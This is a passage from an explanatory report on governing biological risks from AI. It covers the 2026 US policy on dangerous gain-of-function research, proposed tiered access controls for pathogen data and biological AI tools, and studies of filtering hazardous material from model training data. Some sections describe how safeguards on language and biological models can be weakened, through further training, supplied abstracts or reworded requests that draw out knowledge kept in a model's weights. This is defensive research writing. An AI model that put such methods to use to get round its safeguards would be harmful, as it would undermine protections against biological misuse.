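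It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, at home or abroad, and for life-science research in a "country of concern" or by a person or institution of concern anywhere outside the United States. Officials must list these countries, people and institutions. Before funding research in other foreign countries, the funder must check that local oversight is adequate.

The seven outcomes that define dangerous gain-of-function research are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The larger change is that the list of agents is gone. Work on any organism or toxin can now fall under the ban if it could have "significant negative societal consequences". Scientists could check the list quickly, but officials had to update it whenever a new threat appeared.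 A rule based on likely consequences covers even a virus discovered last week, but it leads to much more argument about what counts.

Before applying for funding, the lead scientist must attest in writing whether the project meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse its risks and benefits. A designated official certifies the application, and the funding agency checks it for anything the others missed. Potentially dangerous projects then go to a single independent review body for the whole government, which should give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency. The funder makes the final decision. To win approval, applicants must change the experiment so that it will not become dangerous gain-of-function research, because extra safety measures alone are not enough.

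Anyone whose funded project may have exceeded the permitted limits must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and their eligibility for federal life-science money for up to five years, and the government may treat one scientist's violation as the institution's. Failing to recognise and report an unexpected result can bring the same penalties. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to payment. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money by false statements.

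### Reasons and objections

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) argues on the government's behalf that dangerous gain-of-function research can endanger American lives and that the country had never explicitly prohibited it. The government also presents the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces several "complex and subjective" ones.

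Scientists dispute the policy's clarity most. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the ways agencies might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy was meant to discourage all research connected with infectious disease. The text supports Lipsitch, because it bans dangerous work outright, but a footnote says reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. A scientist therefore cannot know in advance whether a promising but risky project is banned.

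ASM (formerly the American Society for Microbiology) warned that the broad definitions would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to American standards but preferred spending on training and safer laboratories over banning research.

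The government's suspensions so far give these objections some weight. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of that work might still be risky, since a drug-resistant strain would be much harder to treat, but the number of tuberculosis projects suggests that officials have been using broad criteria.

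Others think the controls do not go far enough. The funding agencies set up the new review body. The biosafety advocates Reason describes want oversight from outside the department that funds the research, which would require an act of Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists two bills from March 2025 that would create an independent board. The policy also does not yet cover privately funded research, although universities with federal grants must report risky work funded by others.

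### Implementation since November

The policy gave agencies until October 18 to establish the review body. It set two different deadlines for issuing detailed guidance, November 17 in one passage and January 16, 2027, in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the November date and keeps suspended projects on hold until both the guidance and the review body are in place.

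Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still included the policy among future changes in a version with news from November 16. The earlier deadline was November 17, so the listing does not show that NIH missed it. NIH was also considering comments on a separate draft biosafety policy that would extend local committee review to more kinds of hazardous biological work.

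The guidance will matter a great deal because the policy does not clearly define its main terms. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that one passage requires a review committee only at institutions whose research might be dangerous, while another requires one at any institution with federal life-science funding. A small college with federal funding to study plant growth cannot tell from the policy whether it needs a committee.

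### Whether anyone would notice a combination

On paper, the 2026 policy gives reviewers more ways to notice aggregate risk than any earlier policy. An information hazard can count as a harmful consequence, and scientists must consider "informational" risks when they assess their own proposals. The single review body will see potentially dangerous projects from every agency. Intelligence agencies can contribute what they know, whereas in the bird flu case the analysts became involved late.

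The U.S. Government also requires scientists to halt a project that has passed review if "the research or context changes" in a way that raises the risk. This could apply when another laboratory publishes a result that makes a harmless project dangerous. But the scientist running the project has to notice the other paper, see the connection and report it, even though reporting it may stop the work.

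The review body will not normally see projects that scientists have declared harmless, but it may audit up to a quarter of those declarations each year, chosen at random. If two projects are harmless separately but dangerous together, the chance that both are sampled, even at the maximum rate, is about 1 in 16 (0.25²). For three projects it is about 1 in 64. Auditors who did sample all the projects would still find each declaration true, because each project is harmless on its own. The policy does not require anyone to compare a new proposal with those already approved.

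The review body's charter could also require it to check whether a proposed experiment's results would be dangerous when combined with other research. Its staff would need a searchable record of funded pathogen research, including projects that nobody had flagged, and keeping that record would take far more work than reading the flagged proposals.

The ban would probably still not cover DEEP VZN, since finding and ranking natural viruses does not enhance them. An agency might stop a similar programme under the rules for foreign research, but only if the work involved a country, institution or person of concern, or if the host country's oversight was inadequate. The ranking would be just as informative if the samples came from a friendly country with excellent oversight.

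The largest gap is in computational work. The ban leaves out most purely computational research, such as pooling the results of ten approved projects to look for patterns, or training an AI model on those results, even to design new organisms. It applies only when a proposal includes plans to make or modify the organism. This limit is reasonable because the same methods are used to design vaccines, and a broader ban would catch a great deal of harmless science. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House science office will instead convene an interagency group to monitor AI in biology. The policy does not specify what the group should do if it finds something dangerous. For now, whoever holds the data has more control over whether results are combined than the reviewers who approved the experiments.

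## Restricting datasets and admitting those who need them

Reviewers judge experiments one at a time, but the results often end up in shared databases, where anyone can combine them. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, says in Cognitive Revolution's interview *Bioinfohazards* that the default is still to publish biological data for anonymous download. Some AI developers have responded by leaving data about viruses out of training. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Pannu says these developers have to guess what to leave out because they have no expert guidance on which data are risky. Leaving data out also doesn't stop anyone else from training an open-weight model further on data that are still online.

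Restricting the data themselves would deal with both problems. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed that governments and research funders do this for a narrow set of pathogen data. More than 100 researchers endorsed a broader appeal for some system of data controls, following a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Axios mistakenly reported that they had endorsed the specific framework. A dozen researchers wrote that framework, and an overlapping group worked out the details in a companion paper.

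### The five data levels

The scheme sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, which are named after laboratory biosafety levels but otherwise unrelated to them. The companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues defines each level by what an AI model could learn from the data. Each higher level adds controls to those of the level below.

| Level | What a model could learn | Main conditions of access |
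|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | A registered account, activity logs, limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | How viruses that threaten animals change hosts or escape detection | Proof of identity, a physical security key |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of the particular use, work inside a trusted research environment |
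| 4 | How variants of possible pandemic viruses could become worse than natural strains | Screening in advance, the strictest monitoring |

Data about a single virus can therefore fall at several levels. A map of where people have found it stays at level 0, its genome goes to level 1, and measurements of what its variants do may go to level 3 or 4. A list of dangerous organisms would treat all three alike and would miss any virus discovered after officials wrote the list. The level still depends partly on the organism, because the same measurement matters more in a virus that infects people than in one that infects only pigs.

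Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay at level 0, but nobody keeps the records that would confirm it. Pannu also thinks perhaps a few dozen laboratories, or fewer, produce data for the top two levels. Measuring what a virus does takes a laboratory, money and expertise, while anyone can copy a finished model. It is therefore better to control the data than the model, especially in academic biology, where researchers routinely build on one another's open models. If the riskiest data were secure, developers could also release more models openly, since an attacker would have less of that data to train them on.

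Levels 1 to 4 mention only viruses, so data about bacteria and toxins, including anything like the atlas of venom toxins in Anthropic's fourth case, stay at level 0. Pannu concentrates on viruses because a new pandemic could do far more damage than a toxin or a disease that does not spread between people. This is sensible for a first set of rules, but a company that adopted the levels as its whole policy on hazardous data would have a large gap.

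The definitions are also vaguer than they look. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the older dual-use rules for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, because people answer differently. Their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 apply the same phrase to what a model could learn, which is harder to predict than the result of an experiment. They call the levels preliminary and want experts to translate them into lists of virus families, kinds of data and quantities that a scientist could check without guessing.

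### Quantity and joining

Those rules should cover the quantity of data because a model finds patterns by averaging over many noisy examples. Suppose a gene raises wheat yield by 2% on average, while the yields of individual plots vary with a standard deviation of 10%. The average of n plots has a standard error of 10%/√n. With 25 plots the standard error is 2%, as large as the effect, so nobody could be confident that the gene does anything. With 400 plots it is 0.5%, and the effect is clear. Sixteen farms with 25 plots each could therefore detect the effect by pooling their data, even though no single farm has enough plots to be confident of it.

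Joining datasets can matter even more. One table might give the genomes of a thousand wheat varieties, and another the yields of the same varieties under code numbers. Neither table alone shows which genes raise the yield. Someone who matches the code numbers to the varieties gets a thousand examples linking a genome to a yield, which is what a model needs. *From capability uplift to capability governance* recommends assessing what emerges in biological AI when data, models and other components are combined, instead of assessing each one separately.

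The proposed levels cover a joined dataset in principle, since a model could learn more from it than from its parts. In practice, the scientist who produces the data classifies them before collecting any. A person who later joins two finished datasets collects nothing, so nothing prompts them to classify the result. The rules would need to say that joining restricted data creates a new dataset, which somebody must classify. The Justice Department's rule on bulk data does something similar but simpler by adding up a year of transfers between the same parties.

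Bloomfield and colleagues include one control that could catch users combining datasets. Software would monitor for odd behaviour, such as a sudden surge of downloads, heavy copying shortly before a user leaves a job, or an unusual combination of datasets. From level 2 upwards, institutions would share this monitoring, so a user could not avoid it simply by getting each dataset from a different institution.

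False alarms will be a problem. If two of 10,000 users mean harm, software that flags 90% of harmful users and 1% of innocent ones will flag about 100 innocent people and, on average, 1.8 harmful ones. Investigators can look into a hundred cases, but they will have to be tactful, because nearly everyone they question will have done nothing wrong.

The National Academies have the opposite worry, that biology has too little usable data. In 2025 they found that, apart from genetic sequences and protein structures, biological data were fragmented and well-curated sets for training models were scarce. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was possible because biologists had already put about 200,000 structures into one standardised public database. The National Academies therefore want the government to pay for more such collections and keep them publicly accessible.

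They also think the scarcity of large datasets can help officials anticipate new abilities. A model needs such a dataset first, so its appearance is a sign that an ability may follow. They recommend an "if-then" strategy, in which officials decide in advance to test models for a certain ability if a certain dataset appears. Their examples include data that clearly link viral sequences to the severity of disease, which Bloomfield and colleagues would put at one of the higher levels.

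The two groups worry about much the same data but would act at different times. The National Academies would watch what models do once the data exist, which would not hinder science if the feared ability never appears. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict the data first, because nobody can recall them after publication. For the few datasets at the top levels, restricting first seems better, since officials can open a closed dataset later if tests show that it was harmless. The argument is weaker at lower levels, where restrictions would affect many more scientists.

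The same measurements can also help defenders. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, discusses the governance of biological data as part of preventing an attack, and functional data again as part of building resilience to one. Locking such data away would keep defenders from using it, so most of the practical work is in giving the right people access.

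### Bringing the code to the data

A trusted research environment is a secured computing facility where approved people analyse data without taking them away. Health researchers have used them for years. In England, OpenSAFELY, which started in 2020, lets researchers study clinical records without seeing any individual record. According to Pannu, these records cover about 95% of the population.

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a common blood pressure drug makes elderly patients fall more often. The doctor's institution signs an agreement that limits the work to projects in the public interest, and the doctor completes some training. The dataset's managers approve the project and make available only the variables it needs, with codes in place of names. The doctor then writes and submits a program, which runs on machines that accept no connections from the internet, and a public log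 records that it ran. A person checks every result before it leaves the system. The checker would approve a table showing that 5% of patients on the drug fell, against 4% of the others, but would reject one with a row for the only 97-year-old in a village, because that row could identify the patient.

Managers often summarise these precautions as the Five Safes: safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs. The arrangement would have solved part of the problem that defeated the plan to share the H5N1 details in 2012, because laboratories would have sent programs to a single copy instead of each holding one that could leak. But a single copy is a more attractive target for thieves because it holds the whole collection, so its managers have to protect it much better than an ordinary laboratory would.

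The last step transfers badly from health data to pathogen data. In health research, individual records are private and overall patterns are harmless, so checkers release averages but not records. With pathogens, the overall patterns are often the hazard, while individual records are harmless. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limiting results to aggregate figures and vetted summaries, and adding a biosecurity check. Safety would depend mainly on the biosecurity check, because a rule that allows aggregates through would release the patterns that make the collection dangerous. The checker would need to understand virology as well as privacy.

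A trained model raises the same difficulty in a more extreme form, since its weights encode patterns from the entire dataset. Bloomfield and colleagues would not let anyone export the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. All of Us, an NIH health research programme, already lets researchers build models in its workbench but not take them out. The National Academies doubt that All of Us is a good template for biological data in general, because the export ban prevents scientists from using the data to improve models elsewhere. But they accept that the programme shows how an institution could keep the data, the model and every use of the model in one controlled place.

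Nobody has yet shown that this works for training large models. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the health examples did not involve training on that scale, and that doing so may require special computing clusters or a partnership with a large cloud company. Some of the other protections they list for levels 3 and 4 are also unfinished. They write that keeping data hidden even from the people analysing them is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. A regulator who adopted the top levels today could require approved users, isolated machines and human checks, but not everything in the proposal.

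### Managed access to the tools

One developer or funder interviewed for a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit in Washington, described biological AI tools as a condensed form of the data behind them. If so, there is little point in restricting a dataset while freely releasing a model trained on it. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose four risk levels for the tools, based on how much each tool could help with misuse. A tool's level may rise if its developers used new experimental data, if it produces designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism.

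The checks on users become stricter at each level. Anyone may download a tool at level 1. At level 2, a user must have a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. At level 3, somebody confirms who the user is, perhaps by video call, and looks for publications or other signs of scientific work. At level 4, the user must also need the tool for a specific project, and a grant document or a colleague can confirm this.

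These are the conditions for receiving the full model. If the developer instead hosts the model and lets people send it questions, the conditions drop by one level, because the developer stays in control of it. Hosting also helps scientists who lack the computers or programming skill to run a model themselves. Carter and Butchello point out that a model can be completely open and still be useless to most of the people who would benefit from it.

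Level 2 would change current practice the most because it includes broad models of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated by experiment, many of which researchers are used to downloading freely. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, expresses doubt that university laboratories will cooperate. It took years to persuade such committees to give scientists credit for open software, and most would give none for a restricted release. The laboratory would also have to keep paying to run the service. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. That would help with running costs, but promotion committees would also have to start giving credit for restricted releases.

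Credential checks work best against people without credentials. Pannu considers terrorist groups and lone individuals the main threat, since a government could not easily protect its own population from a pandemic it started, and expects even minor barriers to make a difference. But the people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, and most would probably have passed a check of their email address and publications. *Know your scientist* proposes a remedy borrowed from banking. Institutions would vouch for their researchers, and the host would then monitor each user's behaviour over time. An institution that is part of a weapons programme would vouch for its own staff, so hosts would also need to decide which institutions to trust.

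### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to decide which data belong at which level. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. A committee at their institution or in their region would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would handle the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to a separate body. Unlike the conditions attached to federal grants, the rules would cover companies as well as universities.

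Independence matters because NIH has often both paid for research and overseen it. The proposal keeps some self-regulation, since a university committee would still do much of the first review. A regional committee would have less reason to be lenient with a colleague's project, though its members might know less about the work.

The deadlines and appeals are meant to address a common complaint that access committees are slow and arbitrary. One reason at dbGaP, NIH's database of human genetic and health data, is that a committee made up only of federal employees reviews every request, even a second request from the same scientist. Bloomfield and colleagues report that decisions can take months, that scientists have found some of them obscure or aimed at unpopular lines of research, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. They don't say how long the committees they propose should have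 to decide. The government's 2026 policy on dangerous experiments gives its review body 90 days, which would be far too long for a scientist who only wants to look at a dataset.

All of Us avoids much of the delay by approving people instead of requests. A researcher's institution signs a contract accepting responsibility, and the researcher takes a course, passes an exam and agrees to a code of conduct. After that, each new study needs only a public description. More than a thousand institutions had signed by December 2024. This approach would suit levels 1 and 2 but would not be enough at level 3, where the purpose of the work matters as much as the person doing it.

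Clear rules can also be unfair. Requiring a university email address and a list of publications is quick and treats everyone alike, but it favours people at rich, established institutions. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for scientists in poorer countries, and one wanted a person rather than software to decide. But flexibility brings back the personal judgment that made dbGaP's decisions look arbitrary. A reasonable compromise is to admit anyone who meets the fixed criteria automatically and have a person review only the other applicants, with a deadline and a written reason for any refusal.

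Some scientists may not want to identify themselves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees feared that a record of researchers' interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Bloomfield and colleagues want the Board to be neutral partly for such reasons, but protecting the access logs would also require legal limits on who may read them and for what purpose.

### What stays open

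The scheme applies only to data that scientists have yet to produce. Everything already public stays public, including the viral sequences that researchers used to restore some of Evo 2's missing abilities. This fits Quist's view that it is pointless to guard what an adversary can already collect. NTI adds that a significant amount of biological data does not exist yet. If a certain kind of data doubles every two years, today's data will be a quarter of the total in four years. But an attacker doesn't need most of the data, and nobody knows whether today's public data are already enough for some of the abilities at levels 3 and 4.

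Models may also learn dangerous things from data that the scheme restricts only lightly. Its higher levels would be much less useful if models could work out what viruses do from sequences alone. In 2025 the National Academies found that no AI tool could design a virus from scratch. Common Dreams has since reported on research in *Science* in which a genome model generated hundreds of new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves cite this work as a case where sequences were enough without functional measurements. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, treats it as a reason to build several layers of defence now.

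The result weakens the case for the scheme but does not refute it. Viruses that infect bacteria are harmless to people, and making one that works is a different task from predicting how a human virus would spread through a population. Early experiments with filtered models also suggest that missing data leave real gaps in their abilities. Still, there is little evidence for a proposal that would bind every laboratory in the country. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls*, from an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, argues that such controls could delay misuse by a meaningful amount of time but that nobody is doing the experiments to confirm it. A funder could pay for those experiments without waiting for Congress.

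### The COVID-19 objection

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic critique, recounts that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and vaccine designers were using the results. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March. Much of that laboratory work would probably have fallen at level 3 or 4.

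The genome would have been at level 1, so a vaccine designer would have needed little more than a registered account to get it. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on the remaining data for any pathogen causing a significant and continuing outbreak. But according to the critique, nobody knew in January 2020 how significant the outbreak was, and an expert panel might not have met before the most valuable weeks had passed.

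The exemption also fails to cover older relatives of the virus causing an outbreak. Pannu points out that designers could work so fast in 2020 because scientists had spent years studying the related virus behind the earlier SARS outbreak, and already knew which protein to target. That older virus was not causing an outbreak in January 2020, so detailed data about it would have stayed restricted while the exemption freed data about its new relative. Approved researchers could still have used the older data, and the main conclusions would have been in published papers, but a team new to the field would have had to apply for access in the middle of an emergency.

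The rules could repair both faults by automatically lifting restrictions on data about a new virus and its close relatives once health authorities confirm that the virus is spreading between people. A panel would then have to act to keep the data closed, so any delay would leave it open. But nobody could restrict the data again after the emergency, so it would make sense to exclude level 4 data on enhanced variants from the automatic release and instead give vaccine developers rapid access to it inside a trusted research environment.

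According to Pannu, a Chinese researcher published the first genome without asking the government's permission. A law that requires scientists to have their data classified before sharing them would give a secretive government another way to stop such a researcher. The automatic exemption would not help much, because it depends on the authorities admitting an outbreak.

### Other countries

Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Data that one country restricts can appear on a server in another, where anyone can download them. Pannu is hopeful, because a pandemic would hurt China as much as the United States.

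A shared interest in preventing pandemics may not be enough to make countries restrict their data, since each would like the others to do so while its own scientists publish freely and attract collaborators. The small number of laboratories involved is a better reason for hope. If only a few dozen produce data for the top levels, their funders and governments could agree on restrictions long before there was a treaty, and an agreement covering most of the laboratories would still slow the spread of new data.

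Scientists in other countries would have to believe they could get access. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that some foreign researchers would hesitate to use a platform run by the American government. CEPI, an international coalition that funds epidemic vaccines, faces this problem with the AI system it is building for pandemic preparedness. It plans to set clear access criteria in advance so that responsible users anywhere can get the data and tools they need, and it discussed the question at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa. As with the H5N1 papers, countries that felt shut out might stop sharing data, so a scheme that mostly admitted Americans and Europeans could end up with less of it.

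## Filtering the data a model is trained on

Access rules for new pathogen data don't cover papers, web pages and sequences that are already public, but a developer can leave some of this material out of a model's training data without waiting for a law or for other countries to cooperate. Filtering also happens before the model learns anything. If a finished model is instead trained to refuse dangerous questions, the knowledge stays in its weights, and a cleverly worded request may still bring it out.

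The hard part is finding the hazardous material in a collection of hundreds of millions of documents, which nobody could read.

### Two passes through a billion documents

Developers rarely publish the details of their filters, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one in full. Most of the researchers work at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They wanted to train language models that knew little about subjects related to biological weapons.

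The researchers first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted the terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects, and the researchers dropped those that appeared mostly in ordinary biology. A document with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training data. This check took very little computing, and about 92% of the documents needed no further check.

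The second pass was a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to score how likely a document is to deal with an unwanted subject. It is much slower than a word search, so it processed only the documents that the first pass had flagged. O'Brien and colleagues chose to exclude documents that scored above about 0.01, including many that the classifier rated as very probably harmless. This threshold removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of training, compared with about 2% for a threshold of 0.5.

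The developer then replaces the removed text with other text, so that the model still gets the same amount of training, and trains it. To measure the filter's effect, the developer also needs a second model that differs only in being trained on the unfiltered data. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing that training did. The second model takes as much computing to train as the first, which helps to explain why the public evidence comes from small models.

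A hypothetical example shows how the errors add up. Suppose that 100,000 documents in a collection of a billion are hazardous. The first pass flags 95% of them, along with 1% of the harmless documents. The second pass checks the flagged documents, keeping the flag on 98% of the hazardous ones and removing it from 95% of the harmless ones.

| | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
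| In the collection | 100,000 | 999,900,000 |
| Flagged by the first pass | 95,000 | about 10,000,000 |
| Removed after the second pass | 93,100 | about 500,000 |
| Left in the training data | 6,900 | about 999,400,000 |

The filter removes 93% of the hazardous documents and only 0.05% of the harmless ones, but about five in six of the documents it removes are harmless. A filter mostly removes harmless documents that resemble hazardous ones, so nearly all of the half million harmless documents removed would come from biology, chemistry and medicine. If the collection has five million documents on those subjects, the filter could remove a tenth of them.

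Without the second pass, the filter would leave only 5,000 hazardous documents in the training data but remove ten million harmless ones. The second pass restores 9.5 million of those harmless documents, along with 1,900 hazardous ones. Whether the developer should use it depends on how much a model can learn from the hazardous documents that remain.

The model may still learn a good deal from the documents the filter misses, because important facts seldom appear only once. Removing 93% of the hazardous documents therefore does not mean removing 93% of the hazardous knowledge. Suppose that 20 of these documents state the same fact, and that the filter has an independent 6.9% chance of missing each one. The chance that it removes all 20 is 0.931²⁰, or about 24%, so at least one copy survives about three times in four. This calculation is simplified, because a model may need to see a fact more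 than once to learn it, and because real errors are not independent. A filter that misses one document will tend to miss others written in the same way.

Filtering also gathers hazardous documents into a smaller collection. About one in six of the removed documents is hazardous, compared with one in 10,000 in the original collection. Someone who stole the removed documents would avoid most of the searching that makes scattered information hard to use, so the developer should either delete them or guard them as carefully as the model. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

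### What filtered language models still know

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens of text. They tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that covers subjects close to biological weapons without requiring knowledge that is dangerous in itself. Guessing gives a score of 25%, but they found that always picking the longest answer gives 46%. They therefore removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options side by side, and checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability.

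| Training data | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They did somewhat better when they could compare the options, either because they had kept some knowledge or were still picking up hints from the wording. Filtering hardly changed their average score on four general tests. The filtered models also resisted further training on the removed subjects more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues concede, however, that the amount of further training they tried is not very large in absolute terms.

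The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone gave it to them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. A model that can search the web may therefore find the information its developer removed from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could have searched too, so the model adds little. This is persuasive when a single passage contains the whole answer, but less so when the answer is spread over many sources, because the model then saves the user the work of finding and combining them.

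Circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers apply after training, did better here. It scrambles the model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and it stopped models from answering even when they had the abstract. But unlike filtering, it quickly failed under further training. The two methods therefore work well together, though no combination in the study withstood every attack. Teaching the models false information about the unwanted subjects did not improve on filtering and often raised the models' test scores.

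Anthropic ran similar experiments on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and found a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of detecting harmful documents, from matching a list of names to prompting a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to classify them. The researchers had no labelled documents for testing, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. The large model scored highest, at 0.96 on a measure that combines how much harmful text a filter catches with how often its flags are right. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task scored 0.94. They used the small model because running the large one over the whole collection would have cost too much.

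Anthropic then trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without filtering. On questions about these weapons, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. On the same scale, the two-pass filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 43% of the advantage over guessing in multiple choice and 93% with the options hidden. The comparison is loose because the questions and filters were different. Anthropic's unfiltered model also had so little knowledge of the subject that there was not much for a filter to remove.

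Anthropic's most useful result may come from a two-step filter that failed. Chen and colleagues also tried adding the large model's judgment to the small one's, which should have improved the filtering, given how well the large model had done on the artificial documents. But the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained without filtering. The researchers suspect that real documents differed too much from the ones a model had written for the test. Reporting only that a classifier is 96% accurate therefore shows very little about the model trained on the data it filtered.

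### Larger models and smaller cuts

Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and larger models may learn more from the documents a filter misses. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether filtering becomes less effective as models grow, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small show hardly any dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford filtered out medical content as a stand-in for hazardous content and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

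They also compared document filters, which keep or discard a whole page, with token filters, which can hide individual words and phrases. In a sailor's memoir with two sentences on treating an infected wound, a token filter would hide those two sentences and keep the rest. The developer can let the model read the filtered words without learning to predict them, or replace them with a blank marker. The second method removes more medical knowledge but leaves gaps in the text.

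Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do as badly on medical text as the filtered one. For the largest models, filtering out documents meant that an unfiltered model could match the filtered one with about 30 times less computing, and replacing tokens raised that factor to more than 7,000. Both factors grew with the size of the model. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, but their scores in subjects far from medicine did not fall.

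A 7,000-fold loss of training can correspond to a moderate loss of ability, because language models improve slowly as training grows. The factor does not mean that the model knows one seven-thousandth as much medicine, or that restoring the knowledge would take 7,000 times the work. The trend is more informative than the number. If it continues, filtering will hold back large models more than small ones, because the large ones would have learned more from the missing text.

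Rathi and Radford's results may not hold for more capable models. Their largest model is tiny by current standards, and they suggest that a sufficiently capable one could pick up a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from material that a search tool gives it. As a warning, they cite GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from stray phrases in the English pages it was trained on.

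Labelling errors weaken the filter. Even the best classifier in the study disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and filtering had much less effect when the researchers deliberately added more errors. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing much more text. This removes most of the hazardous material, and a large model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left, but models trained with more text removed did worse at everything.

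One objection to filtering is that a model has to understand a danger to refuse to help with it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model trained with blanked-out tokens declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model succeeded because it could tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That ability is enough to refuse a whole subject, but it won't help a developer who wants the model to discuss vaccines and refuse something closely related, because a filtered model is poor at telling apart the branches of a subject that was removed from its training data.

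### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Training data for biological models is easier to filter in one respect, because public databases usually record which organism a sequence came from. A developer can sort sequences by that label without interpreting any text.

The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 removed viral data before training the versions they released openly, though Evo 2's exclusion did not cover viruses that infect bacteria. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, states that developers rely on such filtering to prevent misuse of open-weight models like Evo 2. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly.

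Until this autumn there was little evidence to support so much reliance on filtering. ESM3's developers had shown that the open version was much worse than an unfiltered version at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and only slightly worse on other proteins. Evo 2 had no unfiltered version to compare against, so nobody could tell how much of its weakness on viruses came from the filter.

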